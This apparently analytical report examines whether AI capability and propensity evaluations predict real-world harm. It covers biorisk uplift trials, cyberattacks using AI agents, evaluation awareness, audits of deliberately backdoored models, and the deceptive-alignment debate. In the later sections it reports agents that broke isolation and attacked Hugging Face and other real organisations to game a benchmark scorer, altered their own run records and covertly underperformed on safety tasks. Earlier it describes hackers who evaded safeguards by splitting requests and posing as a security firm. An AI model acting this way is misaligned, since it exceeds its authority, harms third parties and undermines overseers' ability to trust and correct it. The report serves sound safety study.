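- The ability works outside the test, on problems that nobody has tidied up beforehand.
- People who want to do harm can get at it, either by getting past the developer's safeguards or by using a model without any.
- It adds to what those people could already do with search engines, textbooks, existing tools and one another.
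- The defences fail, including the ones that people put up after seeing the test result.

Few evaluators check all four. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the research on AI and biological weapons and judged it to be at an early stage and often speculative. It argued that anyone claiming AI raises the risk first needs a sound threat model and a robust way to test it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) still called frameworks for anticipating misuse immature, and said that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

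Moderate disagreements about each premise multiply into a large one. Suppose, for illustration, that one person gives each of the four premises an 80% chance, given the ones before it, and another gives each 30%. The first puts the chance that all four hold at 41% and the second at 0.8%, a ratio of about 50. If a study then proved one premise, the figures would rise to 51% and 2.7%, and the first person would still think the danger about 19 times as likely as the second does. So a single study, however good, can only partly close the gap between them.

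### The virology test

The best-documented case of a model passing a dangerous-capability test is in biology. In 2025 Götting and colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions about what has gone wrong in a laboratory procedure and what to do next. Expert virologists who could search the internet averaged about 22% on questions from their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%, better than 94% of the experts.

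Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), who used the test in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, explain why the scores are so low. Each question has four to ten statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects exactly the true ones. Random guessing would succeed one time in 16 with four statements and about one time in a thousand with ten. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question.

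The test measured whether a model can pick out the true statements about a problem that an expert has already described in full. The result supports the claim that o3 could outdo most specialists at this task. It gives less support to the claim that a novice with o3 would succeed in a laboratory, because the novice has to notice the problem, describe it and carry out the remedy. o3 also got more than half the questions wrong. A virologist would probably catch some of those errors, but a novice may follow the bad advice.

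Zhang and colleagues tested the first part of that gap, whether novices can get good answers out of a model. They gave 57 people without much biological training hard written and programming tasks from eight test sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The 47 with programming experience used either several models or only the internet, while the other ten switched between the two from task to task. People using models were 4.16 times as accurate as those using only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the test sets also had scores from experts using only the internet, and the novices with models beat the experts on three of them. The models often scored even higher on their own, so the novices were not getting the best answers the models could give.

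Of the study's participants, 89.6% said they had little difficulty getting information with possible dangerous uses out of the models despite the safeguards. These were 2025 models, and developers have tightened their filters since, so the figure is weak evidence of how easily someone could do this with a current model. The main result also has weaknesses, because ten of the participants did most of the written work and everyone knew whether they were working with models. But an effect as large as fourfold would probably remain if both problems were fixed. Novices with models could do on paper what previously took a trained person.

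### Novices in a real laboratory

In the summer of 2025, the non-profit Active Site tested models of the same generation with novices in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe randomly assigning 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. Both groups could search the web and watch videos, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off.

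For eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus, using a harmless virus. The laboratory had the equipment and materials, but nobody told the participants which to use or how. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from. The main measure, chosen in advance, was how many participants completed all three core tasks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the rates for the separate tasks.

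| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Keeping cells alive (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core sequence, as did five of the 76 without, a difference no larger than chance would produce. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and succeeded at keeping cells alive about six days sooner. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in one analysis and estimated that models multiply a novice's chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. On these figures, the probability that models help is about 85%,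 but a small disadvantage is still possible.

The trial could have detected a very large effect but would probably have missed a moderate one. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the other group to finish. Because so few people finished in either group, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, from 6.6% of novices to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Someone who thought it equally likely that models do nothing and that they double the odds should lower their belief in the doubling from 50% to 40% on learning only that the result was not significant, assuming a 5% false-alarm rate. The same calculation for a tripling gives 22%. The actual counts slightly favored the internet group, which justifies going somewhat lower.

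The successes also look clustered. About 18% of the internet group assembled the DNA correctly and 12% produced the virus. If the two successes were independent, about 2% would have done both, but 6.6% did both and also kept their cells alive. Apparently a few capable people did well at all three tasks. Someone who attempts an attack is unlikely to be a typical novice, so the average effect on novices may matter less than the effect on the most capable few. A trial of this size cannot measure that effect.

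Hong and colleagues also say that their conditions differed from an attacker's. They made success easier by supplying the laboratory and materials, simplifying some steps and not asking participants to combine the tasks into one project. Other conditions made it harder: participants had only eight weeks, could not ask anyone for help and had four hours' training in using models. Two in five participants with models never uploaded a picture, even though a model can often tell from a photograph what has gone wrong. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

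### Bad advice or clumsy hands

The result surprised most experts. Some people took it as confirmation that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the feel for a procedure that people get only by doing it. If that is why the models did not help more, better models will not change much until they can guide a person's physical technique. If the cause was bad advice from the models, the next release could remove the barrier.

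In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), of the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, worked with the research organisation RAND to look for the answer in the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They concentrated on DNA assembly, where a participant has to choose the right components, a computational step, before doing anything by hand. The original count was that 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials had asked for the right ones. But many had also asked for wrong ones, and 27 used a wrong combination in their last attempt. Four more chose the right components but the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded, of whom 12 (41%) did.

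If better advice had put all 60 on the right track and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task, doubling the success rate from 16% to 32%. That is a high estimate, since the people who chose correctly were probably more able than the rest. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly worded questions much better, and they expect that a new trial could find more uplift. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), also from SecureBio, had already argued that people rely too much on lab inexperience as a protection, because the simplest routes to misuse need only basic skills. The reanalysis supports this argument for one task, but hands-on skill may still be the main obstacle in the other core tasks.

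Newer tests are designed to be closer to this kind of work. In November 2026 OpenAI released a set of 100 routine tasks in which an agent has to interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that existing benchmarks use images chosen for scientific papers and may miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work. A higher score on the new test would be better evidence that the ability works outside the test, but it would not show that a novice can use it.

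### What the results did to forecasts

Forecasters have estimated in advance how much a passed test would raise the risk of real-world harm. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the virology test.

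The researchers also asked about a much more direct sign of danger, in which AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make a live virus. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the median for that case as 1.25%. So the experts found a pass on a written test about as alarming as the ability the test was meant to stand in for. Perhaps they assumed that an AI that passed would also give non-experts that ability, or took a pass as a sign that AI was advancing faster than they had thought. Either way, they treated the link between passing the test and helping non-experts, which the laboratory trial later tested, as nearly certain.

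Most of the experts expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. Williams and colleagues found that o3 had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the forecasts imply that the median expert should then have put the risk at 1.5%.

The institute ran another survey after August 2025, before the results of the laboratory trial were out. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that 77 experts and forecasters gave a median probability of 0.3% to an outbreak in 2028 that caused 100,000 deaths or a trillion dollars in damage. This was a different group, with a larger share of generalists, so the result doesn't prove that anyone ignored their own prediction. Still, a similar group gave the same probability as before, for a slightly broader event, after the threshold that was expected to multiply the risk by five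 had been crossed.

The laboratory trial changed forecasters' estimates of the outbreak risk, but only slightly. Before it, the median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with models to finish the core tasks. Virologists' forecasts were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The range of estimates also narrowed considerably from the first survey, in which the middle half ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

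This is one of the clearest cases of an evaluation bringing people's views on catastrophic risk closer together. But the forecasters had also seen one another's answers, and people who see a group's answers tend to move towards the middle. Parry and colleagues cannot separate that effect from the effect of the evaluation. The forecasters did agree on what would count as bad news. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% of people with models succeeded against 5% without, their median estimate of the risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold uplift would only about double the risk, which makes sense if much of the risk comes from laboratory accidents and from people who already have the skills.

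The forecasters expected only 7% of people with models to succeed in a repeat in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would pass written tests and overestimated how much it would help in the laboratory, so it is hard to say whether these forecasts are more likely to be too high or too low.

### Networks that fight back

In cybersecurity, the gap between tests and real-world attacks is narrower. A model that breaks into a simulated network does the work itself instead of relying on a novice to follow its instructions, and it gets immediate feedback on whether an exploit works. But AISI's simulations, The Last Ones and Zero Energy, had no human defenders, so a pass supports only the claim that a model can attack networks that nobody is actively defending.

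Recorded attacks provide some evidence about real-world harm. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health services and government bodies, and to write ransom demands, some of which exceeded $500,000. That November it reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used the same agent against about thirty companies and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign. The hackers broke into a small number of the targets. The model sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as stolen secrets.

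These cases somewhat change the assessment of each of the four premises. The ability clearly worked outside a test. The state hackers gained access without much difficulty by posing as a security firm testing its clients and splitting the attack into requests that each looked harmless. The model seems to have added mostly speed and scale, because the hackers relied largely on tools that anyone can download. Most of the defences held, at least against the models of 2025.

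Neither attacker had a model that could finish The Last Ones, a test no model completed until April 2026. Their models still contributed to real harm because people did the steps the models could not and chose weakly protected targets. A threshold set at completing a whole simulated attack without help would have missed both cases. But neither case was close to a catastrophe, so they are also weak evidence that higher scores lead to mass harm. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems without anyone ordering it, which shows that newer models can get into a real company's systems. It does not show how much a criminal would gain from using them, since no criminal was involved.

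Records of misuse are incomplete. Anthropic can report only what it notices on its own service and decides to publish. Someone who runs a published model on their own computer leaves no record with any developer, and a victim usually cannot tell whether a person or a program wrote the code used in an attack. The known cases are therefore a lower bound on misuse, just as a test score is a lower bound on ability. Developers also have mixed motives for publishing these reports, which show vigilance and advertise a powerful product.

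### Counting only the added risk

Many people think that only the risk a model adds should count. Five of the 76 novices without models completed the core sequence using search engines and videos, and keeping a model from the public would not have stopped them. Restrictions also hinder the students, doctors and security staff who ask about pathogens or software flaws, and who vastly outnumber the attackers. If a model adds nothing to what attackers can do, restricting it hinders these people without making anyone safer. Anthropic took this view in its first policy, which compared its models with search engines and textbooks.

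The estimated harm depends heavily on what the new model is compared with. If each developer measures its new model against the models already on sale, every release may look harmless while the total risk grows. Ten successive releases that each raise an attacker's chance of success by 20% multiply it by more than six. Comparing the new model with the tools people had before any of these models avoids this problem, but it attributes to the newest developer some risk that others created and that withholding the new model would not remove.

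The stronger reply concerns the size of the harm. For an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, an increase in annual risk from 0.3% to 1.5%, the median expert's estimate in 2025, means 1,200 additional expected deaths a year. That is a lot to accept while waiting for evidence, and records of harm accumulate too slowly to settle a dispute about rare disasters on any useful timescale. The chance of getting through ten years without such an epidemic is 97% at 0.3% a year and 86% at 1.5%. Someone who initially thought the two figures equally likely would still give the higher one a 47% chance after ten years without one.

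Ordinary cyberattacks happen daily, so if models made criminals much more effective, insurers and police would see it within months or a few years. Each attack also does limited damage, which makes waiting for recorded harm a defensible policy for data theft and extortion. It is a poor policy for an attack that disables a country's power supply, which is as rare as an epidemic and could be nearly as destructive. People who disagree about whether to wait for evidence may therefore be thinking of different harms.

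### What would settle each domain

For biology, the obvious study is to repeat the laboratory trial with current models. By a standard calculation, a trial with about as many people as last time could detect a fivefold uplift, which forecasters said would roughly double their estimate of the outbreak risk. Detecting only a doubling of the odds, from about 7% to 12%, would take roughly 900 people, six times as many, or a longer trial in which more people finish.

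The first trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to Luca Righetti, one of its senior authors, writing for METR (2026). Four new frontier models came out while it was running. He thinks a practised team could work faster, and proposes a trial every six months to check whether people are still interpreting the quicker written tests correctly. In the meantime, he would let developers release models only if they could tighten the safeguards afterwards, which rules out models whose weights they publish. Money should not be the problem, since Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab has £100 million from the government and up to £200 million promised by OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Part of the lab's task is to ensure that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon.

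A second trial with novices would leave out the people who may be most dangerous. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had trained scientists, and someone with a biology degree can tell good advice from bad. Models may help such people sooner than they help beginners, so a trial limited to novices could detect the danger late. Righetti expects studies of experts to be substantially harder, since there are fewer experts to recruit and no agreed measure of success in original research. Researchers could get around the shortage by comparing each expert's performance on matched harmless tasks with and without a model. The novice trial took over a year to set up and run, so a first answer for experts before 2028 would be quick.

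AISI's simulations leave out human attackers and human defenders, so a study of cyber attacks would have to add both. Researchers could hire people of varying skill, give half of them a current model, and have them all attack copies of real company networks while a working security team tries to stop them. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, so a version with defenders might give results within a year, and rerunning it for a new model would take weeks. Running it with several levels of defence would show how much protection an organisation needs before the model stops making a difference. Meanwhile, police and insurers could record in every investigation whether the attacker used AI. After a year or two, researchers could use those records to check whether success in the exercises correlates with success against real victims.

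## Whether tests can show what a model would choose to do

Trials with novices and security exercises measure what people can do with a model. In a loss of control, nobody asks the model to cause harm, so the risk depends on its propensity to do so unasked, which capability tests do not measure. AISI told OpenAI's models to break into its Zero Energy network, so their success does not show whether they would do so without being told.

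### How a propensity test works

Evaluators put a model in a situation where it could do something its developers would not want, and watch what it does. AISI built such a test around AI safety research, because a model that sabotages this research could make later models less safe in ways that people may not notice. The test simulates work inside an AI company. AISI tried it on three Claude models from 2025 and found no sabotage. AISI has since worked with Anthropic to run an expanded version on early copies of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7.

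Other tests have found worse behaviour. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), its April assessment of Mythos Preview, describes a test in which an outside partner gave the model a half-finished research project that already contained small acts of sabotage. An early version of Mythos Preview was more than twice as likely as Opus 4.6 to continue the sabotage. In a business simulation by Andon Labs, an early version was also much more aggressive than its predecessors. Anthropic considered both findings material but noted that neither situation matched the harms it was assessing, since the partner had supplied the first acts of sabotage and the models in the simulation had been told to maximise profit.

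Barnett and Thiergart's point about staged temptations applies to all these tests. Sabotage shows a fault, at least in situations like the one in the test, but good behaviour may only mean that the model recognised the test or that the scenario didn't trigger the tendency. Further training is the best remedy for a failed capability test, but it doesn't help here, because training a model to misbehave doesn't show what it was inclined to do before.

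### Models that recognise the test

In 2025 Needham and colleagues asked models to tell test transcripts from records of real use, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.92. Models can also suspect a test without being asked. In 2026, according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, researchers who examined Mythos Preview's internal workings found that it suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing without writing this in its reasoning, so people who only read the transcripts would have missed it.

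The effect of the 29% suspicion rate depends on which scenarios raise suspicion. Suppose that suspicion always prevents bad behaviour. If it arose at random, the tests would record 71% of the bad behaviour they should, a minor error that evaluators could correct by multiplying the measured rate by 1.4. But suspicion probably does not arise at random. Although the three Claude models could not reliably tell real work run through AISI's test program from records of real use, AISI found that the scenarios relevant to safety were still somewhat recognisable. If the scenarios that offer a chance to do serious harm make up 5% of a test, all of them could fall within the 29%, and the measured rate of serious misbehaviour would be zero whatever the true rate was.

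Anthropic tried to measure the effect directly by damping the internal signals that go with recognising a test and running the tests again. Mythos Preview then cooperated somewhat more with harmful instructions and misuse, while deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. This is mildly reassuring, but Anthropic concedes that it has no direct evidence that the method would reliably expose a hidden tendency, and it did not use the method in its most realistic audits.

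It therefore relies mainly on records of how its own staff use the model, which it believes avoid the problem because the work is real. But ordinary work rarely includes the strange or extreme situations in which an unusual fault might appear.

### What a clean audit is worth

Alexa Pan works at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned. In July 2026 she asked how likely it was that Anthropic's pre-release assessment of Mythos Preview would have detected misalignment if the model had been misaligned. She argued that confidence in Anthropic's conclusion rests mostly on what people believed about such a model before anyone assessed it.

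The wording of Anthropic's own assessment fits her reading. Anthropic considered six ways Mythos Preview could cause harm, including undermining safety research, leaving weaknesses in code for later models to exploit, and copying itself out of the company. Based on its experience with earlier models and its checks on the training process, Anthropic predicted "with moderate confidence" that the model would not attempt any of them. It then reported that the alignment assessment had found no hidden bad aims, and reached the same conclusion, again with "moderate confidence". The phrase covers a wide range, so the alignment assessment may have changed Anthropic's estimate, but not by enough to change the wording.

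The assessment also depends on capability tests. Anthropic doubts that Mythos Preview could have hidden bad aims throughout the assessment, because it is bad at keeping secrets. In one test, an automated investigator tries to talk a model out of a password, and every recent Claude model gave it up at least some of the time in long conversations. In another, the model has to do a secret second task without a monitor noticing. On runs with long written reasoning, it succeeded about 3.8% of the time, up from about zero for earlier models. But a model with bad aims to hide would have a motive to fail these tests. Anthropic thinks deliberate failure is unlikely but cannot rule it out, partly because it did not train the model on the tasks to see how well it could do. The argument that the model has no bad aims therefore relies on evidence that it is bad at keeping secrets, and that evidence is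 weaker if the model does have bad aims.

Pan's question has a partial answer in Anthropic's trials of its auditing methods on models with planted faults.

| Planted fault | What the auditors found |
|---|---|
| A Claude Haiku 3.5 model with a subtle fault, deliberately made hard to discover | Human investigators found it |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 models with instructions to behave oddly | An automated auditor found 7 of 10 without human help |
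| Four Claude Sonnet 4 models trained to be subtly misaligned | All four stood out from the normal versions, which also behaved worryingly at times |
| Three Claude Sonnet 4.5 models trained to undermine Anthropic, with no training to hide it | A person with an automated auditor found all three and cleared two harmless models |
| A model trained to put flaws into code, in conditions that the audit did not reproduce | The auditors missed it |

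Excluding models that were only following odd instructions, the auditors caught 8 of 9. With so few trials, that supports a detection probability of at least 57%, at 95% confidence. At 57%, the formula for null results implies that a person who gave the model a 5% chance of hidden bad aims before a clean audit would give it about 2% afterwards, and a person who began at 50% would still give it 30%. Even if the true detection probability is 89%, the share the auditors caught, the two would end at 0.6% and 10%. This illustrates Pan's point. Both people saw the same clean audit, and they differ mostly because of what they believed beforehand.

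The 57% figure is also generous because it assumes nine independent trials, and seven of the models came in two batches of close relatives. Anthropic says only one of its major exercises involved a serious effort to make the fault hard to find. The latest miss was the kind that matters most, in which the fault stayed hidden because the audit never created the conditions that would reveal it. Anthropic replies that its monitoring of everyday use does detect that model's sabotage, and that the fault would not have appeared in the way its staff currently use models. The reply is fair, but it relies on monitoring after release, rather than the audit before it, to catch such faults.

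Google DeepMind's case is disputed, as Anthropic's is. Google DeepMind concluded that its Gemini 4 models Argon and Carbon were "highly unlikely" to cause severe harm, but in November 2026 Alek Westover and Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research argued that the company's reports do not demonstrate a low risk of loss of control.

### The incidents of July 2026

The clearest evidence in 2026 of what models would choose to do came from cyber evaluations that were measuring something else. Three organisations found that models had attacked real targets during these tests.

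OpenAI's case is the largest. In July it launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks a model to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be broken into that way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face to look for records of other runs of the benchmark. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. About 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

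At OpenAI's invitation, two METR researchers and one from Redwood investigated on its premises for six days and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They concluded that the agents wanted to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked more than they wanted to steal answers. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and it was the main motive for about 60. About 30 others mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The agents had already worked out the answers to their tasks, but they believed the scorer would disqualify any agent that had not used the specified flaw. OpenAI ran no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the answers they had.

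The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A few held back, including one that refused to join and another that vetoed a plan to email a real researcher because it would be social engineering. But METR found that ethical doubts rarely limited what agents did. In about 1,300 transcripts, between three and six agents considered telling a human about the misconduct, but none did.

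It is harder to judge whether the agents tried to deceive people. At least 20% showed a clear interest in altering the records of their own runs, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small alterations, all apparently experiments. In the cases METR saw, the purpose was to satisfy the automated scorer. Signs that agents wanted to deceive humans were rare and weak. However, no team could have read transcripts of this length in six days, so METR had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the attacking models, do most of the reading. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and could not rule out that it had lied. The reassuring finding about deception therefore needs checking by other means more than the other findings do.

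AISI's accident happened between 25 and 28 July, during a routine evaluation. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters, according to its *Incident Report*. In 10 of 122 runs on two cyber challenges, AISI found a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* attributes 17 of them to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. None succeeded, and AISI knew of no harm, according to the technical report as quoted by Willison (2026). Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI saw "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviours" and had not anticipated how severe the activity would be. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, one contributing factor AISI listed was that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they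 must not do on the internet.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cyber test runs and found that three models had broken into the systems of three organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A misunderstanding with Irregular, the testing partner, had left the test environment connected to the internet. The models had gone through their normal safety training, but Anthropic had not applied the extra filters and monitoring it uses on public versions. Anthropic says these would have blocked the behaviour.

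The three models acted differently. IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* reports that Opus 4.7 got into a database with several hundred rows of production data and continued after recognising that the system was real. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that reached 15 real systems within an hour. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was genuine.

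### What the incidents prove about intent

The breaches at Hugging Face and at Anthropic's three victims show that some models of 2026 will knowingly exceed their authority to complete a task. These breaches were small cases of loss of control, and the models needed no hidden ambition to cause them. Doubting that AI will ever want anything is therefore not enough to dismiss the risk, since an agent that enters a company's systems only to get a higher score does no less harm.

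These cases do not show that any of the models had an aim that outlasted its task. The OpenAI case, if anything, counts against a patient hidden plan, since an agent waiting for a chance to seize power would have had strong reason not to expose itself over a benchmark. But many agents also shared discoveries that did nothing for their own task, and some ran experiments that would almost certainly make them fail it, to benefit agents they called peers. The simplest alternative, that each agent was just maximising its own score, does not explain this behaviour. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to work together in certain cases, which could explain it, but checking that was outside METR's remit.

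A model's beliefs about its target also matter. A model that mistakes a real company for part of the exercise has made a factual error, but one that continues after recognising that the company is real has shown a willingness to intrude. Anthropic's three models include at least one clear case of continuing (Opus 4.7) and one of stopping (the research model). Propensities can therefore differ between models from the same developer, so a verdict on one model is a poor substitute for testing the next.

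These incidents are useful evidence because nobody staged them to tempt the models, so there was no trap to recognise. OpenAI's agents knew they were in an evaluation, and this helped cause the attack, because they were trying to please a scorer. But the conditions were far from normal use. The evaluators had asked for hacking, switched off safeguards and, in OpenAI's case, unintentionally set many impossible tasks. The rates therefore do not apply to ordinary work, and they hardly apply even to other tests. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 8% of runs, while Anthropic found three breaches in 141,000 runs. Those rates differ by a factor of almost 4,000, but AISI counted failed attempts, Anthropic counted successful intrusions, and an unknown share of Anthropic's runs had no route to the internet.

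Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt. It is hard to believe that the Hugging Face attack was one, because METR's investigators took no payment and read the agents' private reasoning. However, OpenAI supplied the transcripts and could remove confidential material from the investigators' report.

It is more worrying that such behaviour can go unnoticed for months. Anthropic's earliest cases dated from April, but the company did not start its review until 23 July. It then found all three within a day or so, and two of the victims had not detected anything. Until then, the absence of known breaches was no reason for comfort, because nobody had searched for them.

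The evaluators had seen milder forms of the same fault. Anthropic wrote in its April assessment that Mythos Preview sometimes took reckless measures to get around obstacles in difficult tasks, and that earlier versions, on rare occasions, seemed to cover them up. From its monitoring, Anthropic estimated that fewer than one in 500,000 responses involved attempts to conceal such actions or dishonesty about them. It did not believe this tendency significantly raised the risk of significant harm. Its propensity tests had found the right fault. If Anthropic made an error, it was in judging how far the fault would go when a more capable model met a harder obstacle.

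In a more ambiguous case from the autumn, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra consistently does worse on safety and alignment tasks than on tasks that measure capability. Pan, on the Redwood Research blog, called this covert underperformance concerning but thought ambitious goals were unlikely to be the cause. Part of such a gap could arise innocently if developers train models harder on other work. Anthropic, for example, says it does not train its models directly to perform well on safety tasks. Evaluators cannot tell from a score alone whether a model has had less practice or is holding back.

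### From weak systems to strong ones

All the models so far have been too weak to take over anything much larger than a company's network. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a model's behaviour under these conditions is little evidence of how it would behave once it could take over, because its situation would then differ in the most important respect. Developers can observe and correct a system only while it cannot overpower them, so if they have misjudged what it will do once it can, they get no second attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test as much as they like on the ground but cannot repair after launch.

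The argument has a strategic version and a simpler one. In the strategic version, a system with its own aims sees that defiance would fail, so it behaves well until defiance would succeed. Its good behaviour would then be no evidence of good aims, because a system with bad aims would behave the same way. The simpler version does not assume deception. A system that has never had the option of taking over has never chosen against it, so neither the developers nor the system itself has any record of what it would do. Better methods of catching deceptive models would weaken the strategic version but not the simpler one.

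The usual reply is that developers build a series of models, each a little more capable than the last, so the ability to hide bad aims should also improve gradually. Developers should therefore catch some models hiding bad aims badly before any model can hide them perfectly. Christiano's expectation that stronger signs of danger would probably come before a catastrophe is a general form of this argument. Anthropic applies the argument to its own models, believing that those up to Opus 4.6 could not have kept bad aims secret through months of heavy use. Since nobody saw signs of such aims, it infers that its way of building models tends not to produce them, and that the next model, built by a broadly similar process, probably lacks them too.

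This reply is only as strong as each model's similarity to the one before. Anthropic gave it less weight for Mythos Preview because the jump in ability from Opus 4.6 was larger than between earlier releases. Anthropic also concedes that a model might decide it could never risk getting caught, and so do nothing wrong for many months, though it thinks its earlier models were not capable enough for that. The inference also has to hold at every step. If each generation has a 95% chance of inheriting the good aims of the one before, the chance that ten generations in a row do so is about 60%. At 99%, it is about 90%. Tests along the way can catch some of the failures, but at the detection rates Anthropic's trials support, they would still miss a significant share.

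The July incidents support part of the reply. Faults appeared early, in systems that could not do lasting damage, and the agents made little effort to hide them from people. The strategic version of the argument therefore seems a poor description of these particular models. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack "a major warning shot" but added that it might be the last one we get.

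That worry is reasonable, because developers train away the faults they find. If the next model behaves well, the training may have removed the tendency, or only the forms of it that the developers knew how to look for, and it is now harder to tell which from the same tests. Early faults help only if people find out what caused them before training them away. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument discounts only good behaviour. Bad behaviour by a weak system is informative on any view, since a system that ignores its limits when it has little to gain gives no reason to expect restraint when it has more to gain. Both sides could therefore agree that July's results were bad news about these models and still disagree about what a year without such results would mean.

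### What would settle it

Investigators could make progress now on the part of the dispute that concerns causes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outsiders to establish whether an agent would have done worse in other circumstances, whether the misconduct came from particular training runs, and whether the developer's planned remedy addresses the cause. METR's own six days at OpenAI covered none of this, and it expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. The case that the attack came from an ordinary, repairable fault would be much stronger if investigators traced it to a specific training mistake, corrected that mistake, and saw the behaviour vanish even in situations unlike the original. Repeated corrections that failed to stop the behaviour would greatly weaken that case.

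AISI's accident suggests a cheaper experiment, which is to rerun the two challenges on a sealed imitation of the internet and change one condition at a time. For example, evaluators could tell the agents exactly what is off limits, or give them only tasks they can solve. If clear instructions were enough, AISI's 8% should fall close to zero. But they may not be enough, since OpenAI's agents were told to use only the specified flaw and still spent days looking for ways round it.

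To answer Pan's question with a number, developers need many more models with planted faults. The people who make them should be trying to defeat the auditors, and the faults should appear only in situations that the auditors have to think of for themselves. Anthropic's one recent miss is more useful than another easy success, because it reveals a weakness in the method. If auditors then caught enough such models in a row, a clean verdict on a new model would be some evidence even to people who had expected the worst.

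Yudkowsky and Soares's claim is harder to test, but its prediction differs from the gradualists'. If systems hold back only because defiance would fail, misconduct should become more common as the opportunity grows, at least among systems that believe the opportunity is real. If misconduct comes from pressure to finish a task, it should rise with the task's difficulty and hardly change with the opportunity. Evaluators could vary opportunity and difficulty separately in simulations, track which runs show internal signs that the model suspects a test, and repeat the experiment on each new generation, writing down forecasts beforehand. A consistent result over several generations would be evidence for one side.

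Behavioural tests cannot cover the case that worries Yudkowsky and Soares, in which a model has a real chance to take over, because nobody can offer a system that chance and then withdraw it. Evidence about that case would have to come from methods that read a model's aims from its internals instead of its behaviour. Developers would first have to show that these methods work on models in which they have deliberately planted known aims.

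## What happened when models reached the thresholds

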